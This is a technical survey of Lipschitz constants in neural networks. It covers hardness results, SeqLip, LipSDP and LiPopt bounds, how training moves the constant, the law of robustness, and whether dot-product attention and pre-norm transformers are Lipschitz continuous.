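Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two weight matrices. The idea is visible in a network that adds up n units:

f(x) = max(0, w₁·x) + ⋯ + max(0, w_n·x).

The gradient of a sum of ReLU units is the sum of the weight vectors w_k of the units that are on. If no w_k is a linear combination of the others, every on-off pattern occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that is a sum of some of the w_k. Finding it is a form of maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, a known NP-hard problem.

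Approximating the Lipschitz constant with a guaranteed accuracy is also hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) considers networks with d inputs and one output, and measures input distance either by the largest absolute change in any one input or by the sum of the absolute changes. It proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true value, for any constant c > 0. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Both results concern worst-case networks, so they don't rule out good bounds for particular trained ones.

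### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, improves on the product bound by measuring how well neighbouring layers align. It splits each weight matrix into two factors, one for the ReLU layer before it and one for the ReLU layer after it, and each factor gets the square roots of the singular values. For each ReLU layer separately, it then finds the slopes between 0 and 1 that give the largest stretch, and it multiplies these largest stretches together. In the cancellation example, the slopes s₁ and s₂ give a stretch of |s₁ − s₂|, which is at most 1.

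An exact search over the slopes takes 2ⁿ steps for a layer of n units, so Scaman and Virmaux used it only up to about 20 units. For wider layers they search by gradient ascent, which they call Greedy SeqLip, and for very large layers they keep only the 200 largest singular values. They compared it with the product bound and with lower bounds from searches for steep inputs:

| Network | Best lower bound | Greedy SeqLip | Product bound |
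|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 inputs, 4 layers | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 |
| Fully connected, 2 inputs, 10 layers | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits, 4 layers | 25.5 | 86 | 174 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits, 10 layers | 107.8 | 820,000 | 4,500,000 |
| AlexNet | none given | 5,450,000 | 36,200,000 |

With only two inputs, a fine grid finds nearly the true constant, so for the ten-layer network with two inputs the product bound is about 1,100 times too large and SeqLip's figure is about 140 times too large. For the convolutional networks, the lower bounds come from simulated annealing, a random search that found only 5.77 where the grid found 17.1. The true constant of the ten-layer convolutional network could therefore be well above its lower bound of 107.8, and it is unclear how much of the gap between that figure and the product bound is due to looseness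 in the product bound.

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, object that SeqLip doesn't give true upper bounds. They are right about the greedy version, because gradient ascent may miss the worst slopes and dropping singular values can only lower the result. Pintore and Després prove that the exact version is a valid bound, but few useful networks are narrow enough for it.

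Pintore and Després also describe a bound by Combettes and Pesquet that remains valid on wide layers. In the formula for the Jacobian, it writes each diagonal on-off matrix D as half the identity plus half a matrix Z with entries between −1 and 1, and then expands the product. For two weight matrices this gives

½ (‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖).

In the cancellation example W₂W₁ is zero, so the bound is ½(0 + 2) = 1. The number of terms in the bound doubles with each ReLU layer, so a network with 20 such layers needs about a million terms. The computation for exact SeqLip grows exponentially with width instead.

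### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the Lipschitz constant without searching over slopes. When the input of a ReLU unit changes by d, its output changes by some a between 0 and d, so a(d − a) is never negative. Their method, LipSDP, combines these inequalities, one for each unit, to prove an upper bound for the whole network.

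In the cancellation example, both units receive the same change d, their outputs change by a₁ and a₂, and the network's output changes by a₁ − a₂. For any numbers d, a₁ and a₂,

d² − (a₁ − a₂)² = (d − a₁ − a₂)² + 2a₁(d − a₁) + 2a₂(d − a₂).

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than d, which proves a bound of 1.

In this example both multipliers are 2, but for a larger network a computer has to find them. The left side becomes ρ times the squared input change minus the squared output change, and subtracting the weighted inequalities from it must never give a negative result. This means that a certain matrix, in which ρ and the multipliers appear linearly, must have no negative eigenvalues. Minimizing ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program, for which solvers find the global minimum, and √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound.

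Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per unit, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of units. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) shows by a counterexample that LipSDP-Network doesn't always give an upper bound. The multiplier for a pair relies on the assumption that two units with the same change in input also have the same change in output. In the cancellation example, this assumption would give a Lipschitz constant of 0 for any biases, although the constant is 1 when one bias is −1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) therefore states the theorem with one multiplier per unit and none for pairs.

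On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip and the Combettes-Pesquet bound. Fazlyab and colleagues also report that their bounds almost equal the true constant, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared them with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the constant. That norm is the steepness the network would have if every ReLU were on, but there may be no such input. For example, no input turns on both ReLUs in max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 although the product of its weight matrices is 2.

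LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes to bound a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units. It took about as long for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units, but only after Fazlyab and colleagues split that network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. Each split ignores the alignment between neighbouring pieces, which is the same weakness the product bound has. The method can handle a convolutional network only by writing it out as a much larger fully connected one.

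### Polynomial optimization

LipSDP gives bounds in Euclidean distance. Converting one to the maximum norm multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, or 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. Latorre and colleagues designed LiPopt for the maximum norm. It replaces the slope of each unit with a variable between 0 and 1, which turns the network's rate of change in any given direction into a polynomial. The maximum of this polynomial over all slopes and directions is a Lipschitz bound.

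To prove that a polynomial p is at most λ, they write λ − p as a sum of products of the variables s and the differences 1 − s, all with positive coefficients. Since every s lies between 0 and 1, such a sum can't be negative. In the cancellation example, an increase in x changes the output at rate s₁ − s₂, and

1 − (s₁ − s₂) = (1 − s₁) + s₂,

so the rate is at most 1. Finding the coefficients is a linear program, which solvers handle at larger sizes than semidefinite programs. Allowing products of more factors gives tighter bounds but makes the program grow quickly. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units, products of two factors give about 1.5 million unknowns and products of three give about 930 million. Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers by using only variables that the network's connections link, so the method suits convolutional and pruned networks.

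They tested it on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, after removing 95% of the weights, which left the accuracy unchanged. The network was fully connected before pruning, not convolutional. The figures are for the score of the digit 8, with input changes measured in the maximum norm:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm among 50,000 random points (a lower bound) | 84.2 |
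| LiPopt with up to 4 factors | 88.3 |
| LiPopt with up to 3 factors | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite program (SDP) | 98.8 |
| Product bound | 691.5 |

This semidefinite program differs from LipSDP, which Latorre and colleagues left out because the conversion factor made it uncompetitive. The constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, an interval less than 5% wide, and the product bound is about eight times too large. The network has only three weight matrices and few remaining weights, so the test is weak evidence about deep convolutional networks.

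### Larger networks

Researchers have since tried to match LipSDP's accuracy with less computation. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which gives the same bound and saves more time as the network gets deeper. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments, and that EP-LipSDP keeps LipSDP's best bound while turning the program into an optimization over eigenvalues.

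*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still finds that LipSDP has severe scaling problems on the deep and wide networks used in practice, and that its faster variants are in general much less scalable than the product bound. The first convolution of ResNet-50 alone feeds 802,816 ReLUs, about 16 times as many units as in the 50,000-unit network that Fazlyab and colleagues had to split into pieces.

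Pintore and Després propose an improvement for the maximum norm that takes less computation. They replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices, and take the norm of the result. This bound is never larger than the product bound in the same norm. For the earlier network that doubles one number and halves the other, then does the opposite, it gives the true constant of 1, while the product bound gives 4. But taking absolute values removes any cancellation between weights of opposite sign, so for the weights (1, 1) followed by (1, −1) their bound is still 2.

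Designers can also avoid the problem by building networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product bound is at most 1 at any depth. For ordinary large networks, the global bounds that are feasible to compute provide very little information. For example, Scaman and Virmaux's product bound for AlexNet allows a change of length 0.01 in the image to move the class scores by up to 362,000.

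## How does training change the Lipschitz constant?

In the networks that researchers have measured, training raises the Lipschitz constant, often to tens of times its initial value. A network needs a large constant to fit examples that lie close together but have different labels. If two images are 0.5 apart and the network must output 1 for one and −1 for the other, its constant is at least 4. The final constant also depends on the size of the network, the errors in its labels and the training method.

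### Measurements during training

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked the Lipschitz constants of networks during training, mostly without constraining them. Their lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm among the training examples, and their upper bound is the product bound. They chose these bounds because tighter methods are too slow for all but small datasets.

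Their simplest networks have one hidden layer and classify MNIST1D, a harder variant of MNIST with 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. In one run with 256 hidden units, the lower bound was 0.37 before training, 8.0 after 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) and 19.4 after 50,000. Averaged over four runs, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product bound 10-fold. Many theories of very wide networks assume that training hardly moves them from their random starting point, but the constant changed a lot even at this width.

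Khromov and Singh describe the two bounds as rapidly drifting apart. In these small networks, the difference between the bounds did grow rapidly, but their ratio hardly changed at 256 units and shrank about fourfold at 65,536 units.

The ratio did grow for ResNet-50, which they trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its product bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The trends they fitted from epoch 60 onwards imply that by epoch 90 the lower bound rose by about 22%, while the product bound rose at least 17-fold. Some of this gap is avoidable, because they did not merge each batch normalization with the convolution before it.

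They also measured a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, but only from below, since attention has no finite constant on the whole input space.

### How close the lower bound comes to the constant

Khromov and Singh first tested a network with two inputs, trained on 45 points from three overlapping classes. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8, the largest among a million points covering a square around them was 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to those boundaries because the classes overlapped.

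For larger networks they could only sample more inputs:

- For MNIST1D they added the test set and a million weighted averages of pairs of examples. The largest norm stayed much closer to the original lower bound than to the product bound.
- For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they took the 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the highest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms rose by a factor of less than 2.
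- For small convolutional networks they altered the training images adversarially. In the six networks they list, the largest norm changed by at most about 6%, sometimes downwards.

These results support using the lower bound to estimate the steepness near the data, which Khromov and Singh call the effective Lipschitz constant. They are much weaker evidence about the constant over all possible inputs, because sampling can miss a narrow steep region and the adversarial changes were chosen to raise the loss, not the Jacobian norm. Latorre and colleagues' proven bound for a small pruned network is better evidence about that constant.

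Computing the lower bound on all of ImageNet for one ResNet-50 checkpoint takes almost as much compute as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used 200,000 images. For ResNet-18, samples of that size gave a lower bound about 10.5% below the maximum over the full training set.

### Width and double descent

Making a network wider first raises the constant and then lowers it. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The figures are from a single run of each network, and the numbers of weights for the two widest follow from the design:

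| Channels in the first layer | Weights | Largest Jacobian norm on the training images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The norm peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training data. Here that is roughly where the number of weights equals the number of images. The error on new images often follows the same curve as the network grows, falling, rising to a peak at the threshold and then falling again, which is called double descent. The usual explanation is that a network at the threshold has just enough weights to fit the data but too few to fit it smoothly, while a larger network can fit the data in many ways and training tends to find a smooth one.

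Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) independently found the same peak in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s with 1 to 64 channels in the first stage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with random labels on up to 20% of the images. They left out batch normalization and weight decay so that only the width would vary. Their "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the root mean square of the Jacobian norms on the training data. It measures typical steepness rather than the maximum, so it is a weaker lower bound than Khromov and Singh's. As width increased, both this measure and the product bound rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell. They saw similar curves for vision transformers and for machine translation.

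The product bound does not always come down again. In Khromov and Singh's one-hidden-layer networks trained on MNIST1D, it seemed to start rising again at large widths.

### The link to the curvature of the loss

Gamba and colleagues connect a network's sensitivity to its input with its sensitivity to its weights. Take a network with one output f, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to the numbers that the first weight matrix W₁ produces from an input x. The gradient with respect to x is W₁ᵀg, which has length at most ‖W₁‖ ‖g‖. The gradient with respect to the entries of W₁ has length ‖g‖ ‖x‖. It follows that

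‖gradient of f in x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient of f in the weights‖.

If small changes to the weights hardly affect the network's output for a training example x, small changes to x hardly affect the output either, unless the first-layer weights W₁ are large or x is tiny.

When a network fits its data exactly under squared error, its average squared gradient with respect to the weights equals the total curvature of the loss (the trace of its matrix of second derivatives). A flat minimum therefore implies a small typical Jacobian norm on the training data. Gamba and colleagues found that this curvature also peaked near the interpolation threshold.

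The inequality works in only one direction, so a sharp minimum does not necessarily mean a steep network. Their theorem about curvature assumes squared error, but they trained their networks with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class. The matching peaks are consistent with their explanation but do not show that curvature controls the Lipschitz constant.

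### Wrong labels

Khromov and Singh also varied the share of shuffled CIFAR-10 labels from 0% to 100%. For a network of fixed size, the largest Jacobian norm rose with the share of shuffled labels up to a point and then fell. While the network can still memorize the wrong labels, its output has to change sharply near the mislabeled images. Once there are too many to memorize, it does better by ignoring them. For example, if every label is randomly 1 or −1 and the network cannot memorize them, its best output is 0 everywhere, which has Lipschitz constant 0, so a low constant can mean that a network has learned nothing.

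Larger networks reached the turning point only when more labels were shuffled. Very wide networks also fitted random labels with a smaller Lipschitz constant than narrower ones did.

### The universal law of robustness

Theory gives a reason why a small network that fits noisy data must be steep. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n random training examples with d input numbers each and a class of functions with p parameters. They make these assumptions:

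- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and are partly random, so that even the best prediction from the input has an average squared error σ² above zero.
- The parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the function only by a limited amount.
- The inputs have length about 1 and satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most of them. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are an example, and the proof also covers mixtures of such distributions.

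Suppose a function in the class has an average squared error on the training set of at most σ² − ε, so that it has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithms.

The proof uses isoperimetry to show that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability at most of order exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. It is therefore very unlikely that any of them fits unless p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

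CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 images with d = 3,072 numbers each. For a network with p = 10 million parameters, nd/p is 15.36 and its square root is about 3.9. The square root falls to 1 at about 154 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke construct a fit about as smooth as the law allows by placing a small bump on each training example, which takes n(d + 1) parameters.

The figure of 3.9 leaves out constants, so it is not a lower bound for any particular trained network. The version of the proof that includes them multiplies the root by ε/100, so with ε = 0.1 the proven minimum is below 0.004. The figure also assumes images of length 1. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a CIFAR-10 image can be up to 55 long, and for images of that length 3.9 becomes about 0.07. Nobody knows exactly how much of the label noise a real network has fitted, or whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry.

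Even with all of that settled, the law would give only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant. A network with a billion parameters can still have an enormous constant, and adding parameters does not by itself reduce it. The law also applies only to the function's steepest point. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so the law does not limit typical steepness, which Gamba and colleagues measured.

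Under the law, distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one) improves the trade-off only by a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. If all but s of the weights are zero, s replaces p in the law, again up to a logarithmic factor. The law does not apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, calling the discussion highly speculative. They guessed that the images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions rather than 784, which puts nd between 10⁶ and 10⁷. In other researchers' earlier experiments, networks became robust at 200,000 to 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated that a robust model needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, more than the robustly trained networks of the time had. But they also cited an estimate that ImageNet has only about 40 effective dimensions, which would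 lower the requirement to about 6 × 10⁸, a size those networks had already reached. The prediction for real data therefore depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which is hard to measure.

Without isoperimetry, the known lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution of inputs in a bounded region and proves lower bounds of order √(n/p) for neural networks and n^(1/d) for arbitrary functions. In the CIFAR-10 example, these are about 0.07 and 1.004, again ignoring constants.

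*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines how a smooth network that has fitted noise behaves on new data. Suppose the noise variance σ² is 0.25 and the network fits its training labels exactly with a Lipschitz constant of 1. If an attacker can move each input by 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.01 on the training set but at least 0.25 on new data, so the network looks robust only on the examples it has memorized.

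### What pushes the constant up and down

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a network's scores are scaled up, even when every answer is already right. With two classes, the loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Multiplying all scores by 4 also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 4 and leaves every prediction unchanged. This cannot be the whole explanation for the constant's growth, because Khromov and Singh also saw it grow under squared error, which gives the scores fixed targets. The final constants were only slightly lower than under cross-entropy.

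In Khromov and Singh's MNIST1D networks, going from 100 to 4,000 training examples raised the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant about fourfold. From two hidden layers to five, the lower bound of the trained networks grew roughly as the square of the depth, although it fell with depth before training. Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, gave much higher constants than plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Adam also moved the weights further from their starting values.

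Khromov and Singh's proof that the constant can grow at most in proportion to the number of training steps has a gap. The proof divides a bound on the largest difference between two outputs by the largest distance between two inputs, which does not bound the slope between nearby inputs. On the interval from −1 to 1, the network with the narrow ramp has outputs at most 1 apart and inputs up to 2 apart, so this reasoning would give 0.5, but the network's constant is 100.

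Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pushes the constant down. Reducing all the weights of a 20-layer ReLU network without biases by 1% reduces its constant by about 18%. Khromov and Singh found that stronger weight decay lowered the largest Jacobian norm in a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. More dropout, which switches off random units during training, also lowered it.

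Gradient noise, which arises because each training step uses only a small batch, has some effects that raise the Lipschitz constant and others that lower it. According to Luo and colleagues, how the constant evolves during training remains an open problem. They describe a model that treats the weights as a continuous-time process with random perturbations and tracks the product of the layers' spectral norms. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), develops this model using the first and second derivatives of the spectral norm.

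For a process of this kind, standard stochastic calculus splits the change in a layer's spectral norm into three parts:

1. The average gradient can raise or lower the norm, depending on whether it strengthens or weakens the direction that the layer stretches most.
2. The noise along that direction moves the norm up and down at random and averages out.
3. The noise also has a second-order effect, which on average never lowers the norm.

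The 2 by 2 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, illustrates the third effect. Adding 0.1 or −0.1 at random to each diagonal entry changes the norm to 1.1 in three of the four cases and to 0.9 in the other, so the average norm is 1.05.

Gradient noise can lower the Lipschitz constant indirectly, by influencing which minimum training converges to. Noise keeps pushing the weights away from a minimum, and a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies their distance from it by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss there. If h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training cannot stay at that minimum. It can stay only at flatter minima, where Gamba and colleagues' inequality limits how steep the network can be on its training data.

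## Why were transformers said not to be Lipschitz continuous?

The upper bounds for convolutional networks all start from a finite Lipschitz constant for each layer. This method fails for transformers because dot-product self-attention has no such constant if the token vectors can be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues prove this for a layer with a fixed number of tokens, with distances measured in any p-norm, including the sum of absolute changes (p = 1), Euclidean distance (p = 2) and the largest absolute change (p = ∞).

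### The proof for tokens that are single numbers

Kim and colleagues write out the proof for one attention head and tokens x₁, …, x_N that are single numbers. The product of the query weight and the key weight is then a number a, and the value weight only rescales the result, so it can be left out. The output for token i is a weighted average of all tokens:

f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, with P_ij = exp(a x_i x_j) / Σ_k exp(a x_i x_k).

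The derivative of this output with respect to the token's own value is a diagonal entry of the Jacobian, and it has three terms:

∂f_i/∂x_i = a · Var_i + a · P_ii · x_i (x_i − f_i) + P_ii.

Here Var_i is the variance of the tokens, with the attention weights as probabilities. This variance appears because raising x_i changes the score of each token j in proportion to x_j. When a is positive, weight moves from the smaller tokens to the larger ones, and the average moves further if the tokens are more spread out. The middle term appears because x_i is also a key in its own score, and the last because x_i is one of the numbers in the average.

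Now set x_i to zero. Every score for token i is then zero, so each weight is 1/N whatever the other tokens are. The middle term vanishes and the derivative becomes

a · (variance of x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

The other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the variance is unbounded, and so is the size of the derivative. This holds for every p-norm, because moving one token by h is a step of length h in all of them, and the whole output changes by at least as much as f_i does.

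### A worked example

With a = 1, the three tokens 0, r and −r have variance 2r²/3, so the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is 1/3 + 2r²/3. The derivative is 67 at r = 10 and 6,667 at r = 100.

Small steps show the same effect. When r = 10 and the first token is at 0, it puts weight 1/3 on each token and its output is 0. Moving it to 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and the output to 5.8. When r = 100, moving it from 0 to 0.01 changes the output from 0 to 57.5. The output moves ten times as far for a step one tenth as long, so the steepness grows with the square of r.

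The steep region around zero is roughly 1/r wide. With r = 10, the derivative has fallen to about 0.009 by the time the first token reaches 1, because almost all of that token's attention weight is then on the token at 10. Sampling can therefore miss the steep region, as it can miss a narrow ramp in a ReLU network.

The same argument works for vector tokens, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't generally make the layer Lipschitz, because some token vector usually makes the query plus its bias zero. Kim and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically by searching for steep inputs to a trained dot-product layer, and the Jacobian norm kept rising.

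The theorem assumes only that none of the weight matrices is zero, which is slightly too weak for vectors. If the query matrix copies a token's first coordinate into the first position and the key matrix copies its second coordinate into the second position, every query is perpendicular to every key. All scores are then zero, and the layer takes a plain average, which has a finite Lipschitz constant. Trained weights are very unlikely to cancel exactly like this.

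### Attention by distance

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, L2 attention, which scores two tokens by how close they are. The score between tokens i and j is

−‖q_i − k_j‖² / √w,

where q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, and w is the width of the head. Softmax then turns the scores into weights as usual. They also multiply each head's output by an extra matrix built from the query weights, which the proof of their bound needs.

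For this change to work, the query and key matrices must also be equal, or "tied". For example, suppose tokens are single numbers, w is 1, the query is x and the key is 2x. For the tokens r and 0, the first token's query is r and the keys are 2r and 0. Both keys are at distance r from the query, so both tokens get weight 1/2 however large r is. The derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is then 1/2 − r², which is again unbounded.

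With tied query and key weights, a token is at distance zero from itself, so its own score is the highest possible. The attention weights of distant tokens shrink exponentially, much faster than the squared distances grow. For the tokens 0, r and −r, with query and key both equal to x, the derivative never exceeds about 1.65, whereas it reached 6,667 under dot-product attention.

The general proof limits the weighted average of squared distances from a token, measured between scaled queries. With N tokens it is at most c, where c solves c · exp(c + 1) = N − 1. This c is about 4.4 for 1,000 tokens and 10.5 for a million. The resulting Lipschitz bounds are products of weight norms and a factor that depends on the number of tokens:

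- In the maximum norm, the factor grows at most in proportion to log N.
- In Euclidean distance, it grows at most in proportion to √N · log N.

Neither bound depends on the size of the tokens, so both hold on the whole input space.

To test the bounds, Kim and colleagues searched for inputs that maximize the Jacobian norm of a one-dimensional layer with N tokens, for N from 100 to 1,000. In the maximum norm, the largest values they found grew at nearly the same rate as the bound, so the growth with log N seems to be real. In the Euclidean norm, the largest values appeared to grow only like log N. The extra factor of √N in the Euclidean bound comes from bounding each token's output separately and then combining the N bounds, and may be unnecessary. But the search was less reliable in this norm and may have missed inputs with larger Jacobian norms.

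### Training results

Kim and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice by training small transformers to predict the next character in Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They kept the learning rate fixed instead of gradually raising and then lowering it, as is usual. The table gives the test loss for some of the depths they tried (lower is better). The last column is for a version that divides each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound, which makes the layer invertible when combined with a residual connection.

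| Layers | Dot-product | Distance, tied weights | Distance, divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 18 | failed to train | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Dot-product models with more than 10 layers failed to train, while both distance versions trained stably up to 18 layers, the most that fit on one GPU. The three types had similar best results (1.017, 1.008 and 1.029), so the main advantage of distance attention was stability. Distance attention took about as long to compute as dot-product attention.

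The experiment does not show that Lipschitz continuity made training more stable, because the distance layers also started with smaller weights, which can stabilize training on their own. These weights were at most about 0.003 in size, compared with about 0.03 or more for the rest of the network and for dot-product attention.

Kim and colleagues also fed trained one-layer models inputs with one token at zero and the others random. The outputs of dot-product attention were spread much more widely than the inputs, which they attribute to attention's large Jacobian. But attention takes a weighted average of value vectors, and this average can't be longer than the longest of them, so the wide spread must come at least partly from the value and output matrices. These matrices are linear and have finite Lipschitz constants.

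### What the theorem covers

The abstract of the paper limits the claim to an "unbounded input domain". Kim and colleagues also state that dot-product attention is Lipschitz on a bounded set, for example when every input number lies between 0 and 1. They preferred distance attention for two reasons:

1. They stress that the guarantee is unhelpful if the constant is very large. In the example with three tokens, confining all tokens to between −100 and 100 makes the constant finite, but it is still at least 6,667.
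2. Each attention layer in a transformer receives inputs from a different bounded set, which depends on the weights of the layers before it. Passing every layer's input through a sigmoid would put them all in the same set, but it can make gradients vanish during training.

Normalization layers, which most transformers already have, also limit the size of the token vectors.

*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2020) proves that attention is Lipschitz continuous under suitable assumptions, including boundedness. It treats the tokens of a text as a probability distribution over points in space and measures the distance between distributions. This result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one from the same year because the two allow different inputs.

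### From one layer to "transformers"

In the original paper, Kim and colleagues extend their conclusion from the attention layer to the whole model, writing that dot-product attention "(and hence the standard Transformer)" is unsuitable when an application requires a Lipschitz network. This is reasonable practical advice, because the rule for compositions gives no bound when one of the layers has no Lipschitz constant, but the whole network may still have one. For example, x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, but tanh(x)² has one, about 0.77, because the output of tanh stays between −1 and 1. The statement that transformers are not Lipschitz therefore extends a theorem about one layer to the whole model and drops the theorem's condition that the inputs are unbounded.

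Dot-product attention is not globally Lipschitz because its derivative grows without limit, and the Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the derivative at any point. One passage of a 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues also changes the reason, saying that attention is not globally Lipschitz because its Lipschitz bound grows with the length of the sequence and the size of the input. A growing upper bound can't prove this. For example, the slope of sin x is never more than 1 + |x|, which grows without limit, yet the Lipschitz constant of sin x is 1.

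Luo and colleagues later attribute a different reason to the same theorem, that the Lipschitz constant depends on sequence length, which has no limit. By this standard, they conclude that a variant that rescales queries, keys and values to norm 1 is not globally Lipschitz, because its bound grows with the square of the sequence length. Distance attention would not be Lipschitz by this standard either, since its constant in the maximum norm also appears to grow with sequence length, but they list it as Lipschitz continuous.

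Sequence length affects how large the constant can be, but the theorem holds even when the number of tokens is fixed. Two tokens are enough to make the derivative unbounded. For the tokens 0 and r, with a = 1, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is r²/4 + 1/2, which is 25.5 at r = 10 and 2,500.5 at r = 100.

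## Are trained transformers Lipschitz continuous after all?

Trained transformers are Lipschitz continuous if they use the standard pre-norm design. A pre-norm transformer normalizes the input of every attention block, so no attention layer receives the arbitrarily large vectors that Kim and colleagues' theorem relies on. If the epsilon in the normalization layers is above zero and the weights are finite, the whole model has a finite Lipschitz constant on all possible embeddings. However, the bound from the proof is far too large to be useful.

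### The proof for a pre-norm transformer

Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measures the distance between two sequences by the token whose vector differs most, because the proof is shortest in this distance. For n tokens, the Euclidean distance is between 1 and √n times as large. A Lipschitz constant that is finite in one distance is therefore finite in the other, and the two constants differ by at most a factor of √n.

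LayerNorm acts on each token separately. For a vector x with d entries, mean m and standard deviation σ, it computes

LN(x) = γ · (x − m) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where γ and β contain a learned scale and a learned shift for each entry. The vector x − m has length σ√d, so after the division it is shorter than √d. The output therefore lies in a ball of radius R = √d · max|γ| + ‖β‖, however long x was. RMSNorm works the same way without m and β.

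The slope of the layer has a limit too. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the Jacobian of the fraction. With y = x − m, it is

1/√(σ² + ε) · (I − yyᵀ / (‖y‖² + dε)).

The matrix in brackets shrinks vectors along y and leaves those perpendicular to y unchanged. The norm is therefore 1/√(σ² + ε), which is at most 1/√ε, so LayerNorm as a whole has a Lipschitz constant of at most max|γ|/√ε.

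Kim and colleagues had already shown that LayerNorm is Lipschitz, in an appendix to the paper that proves attention is not. Their bound is for the maximum norm, and they call it loose. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) quotes it as max|γ| · (d² − 2)/(d√ε), which is about 768 times the Euclidean bound for vectors of 768 entries.

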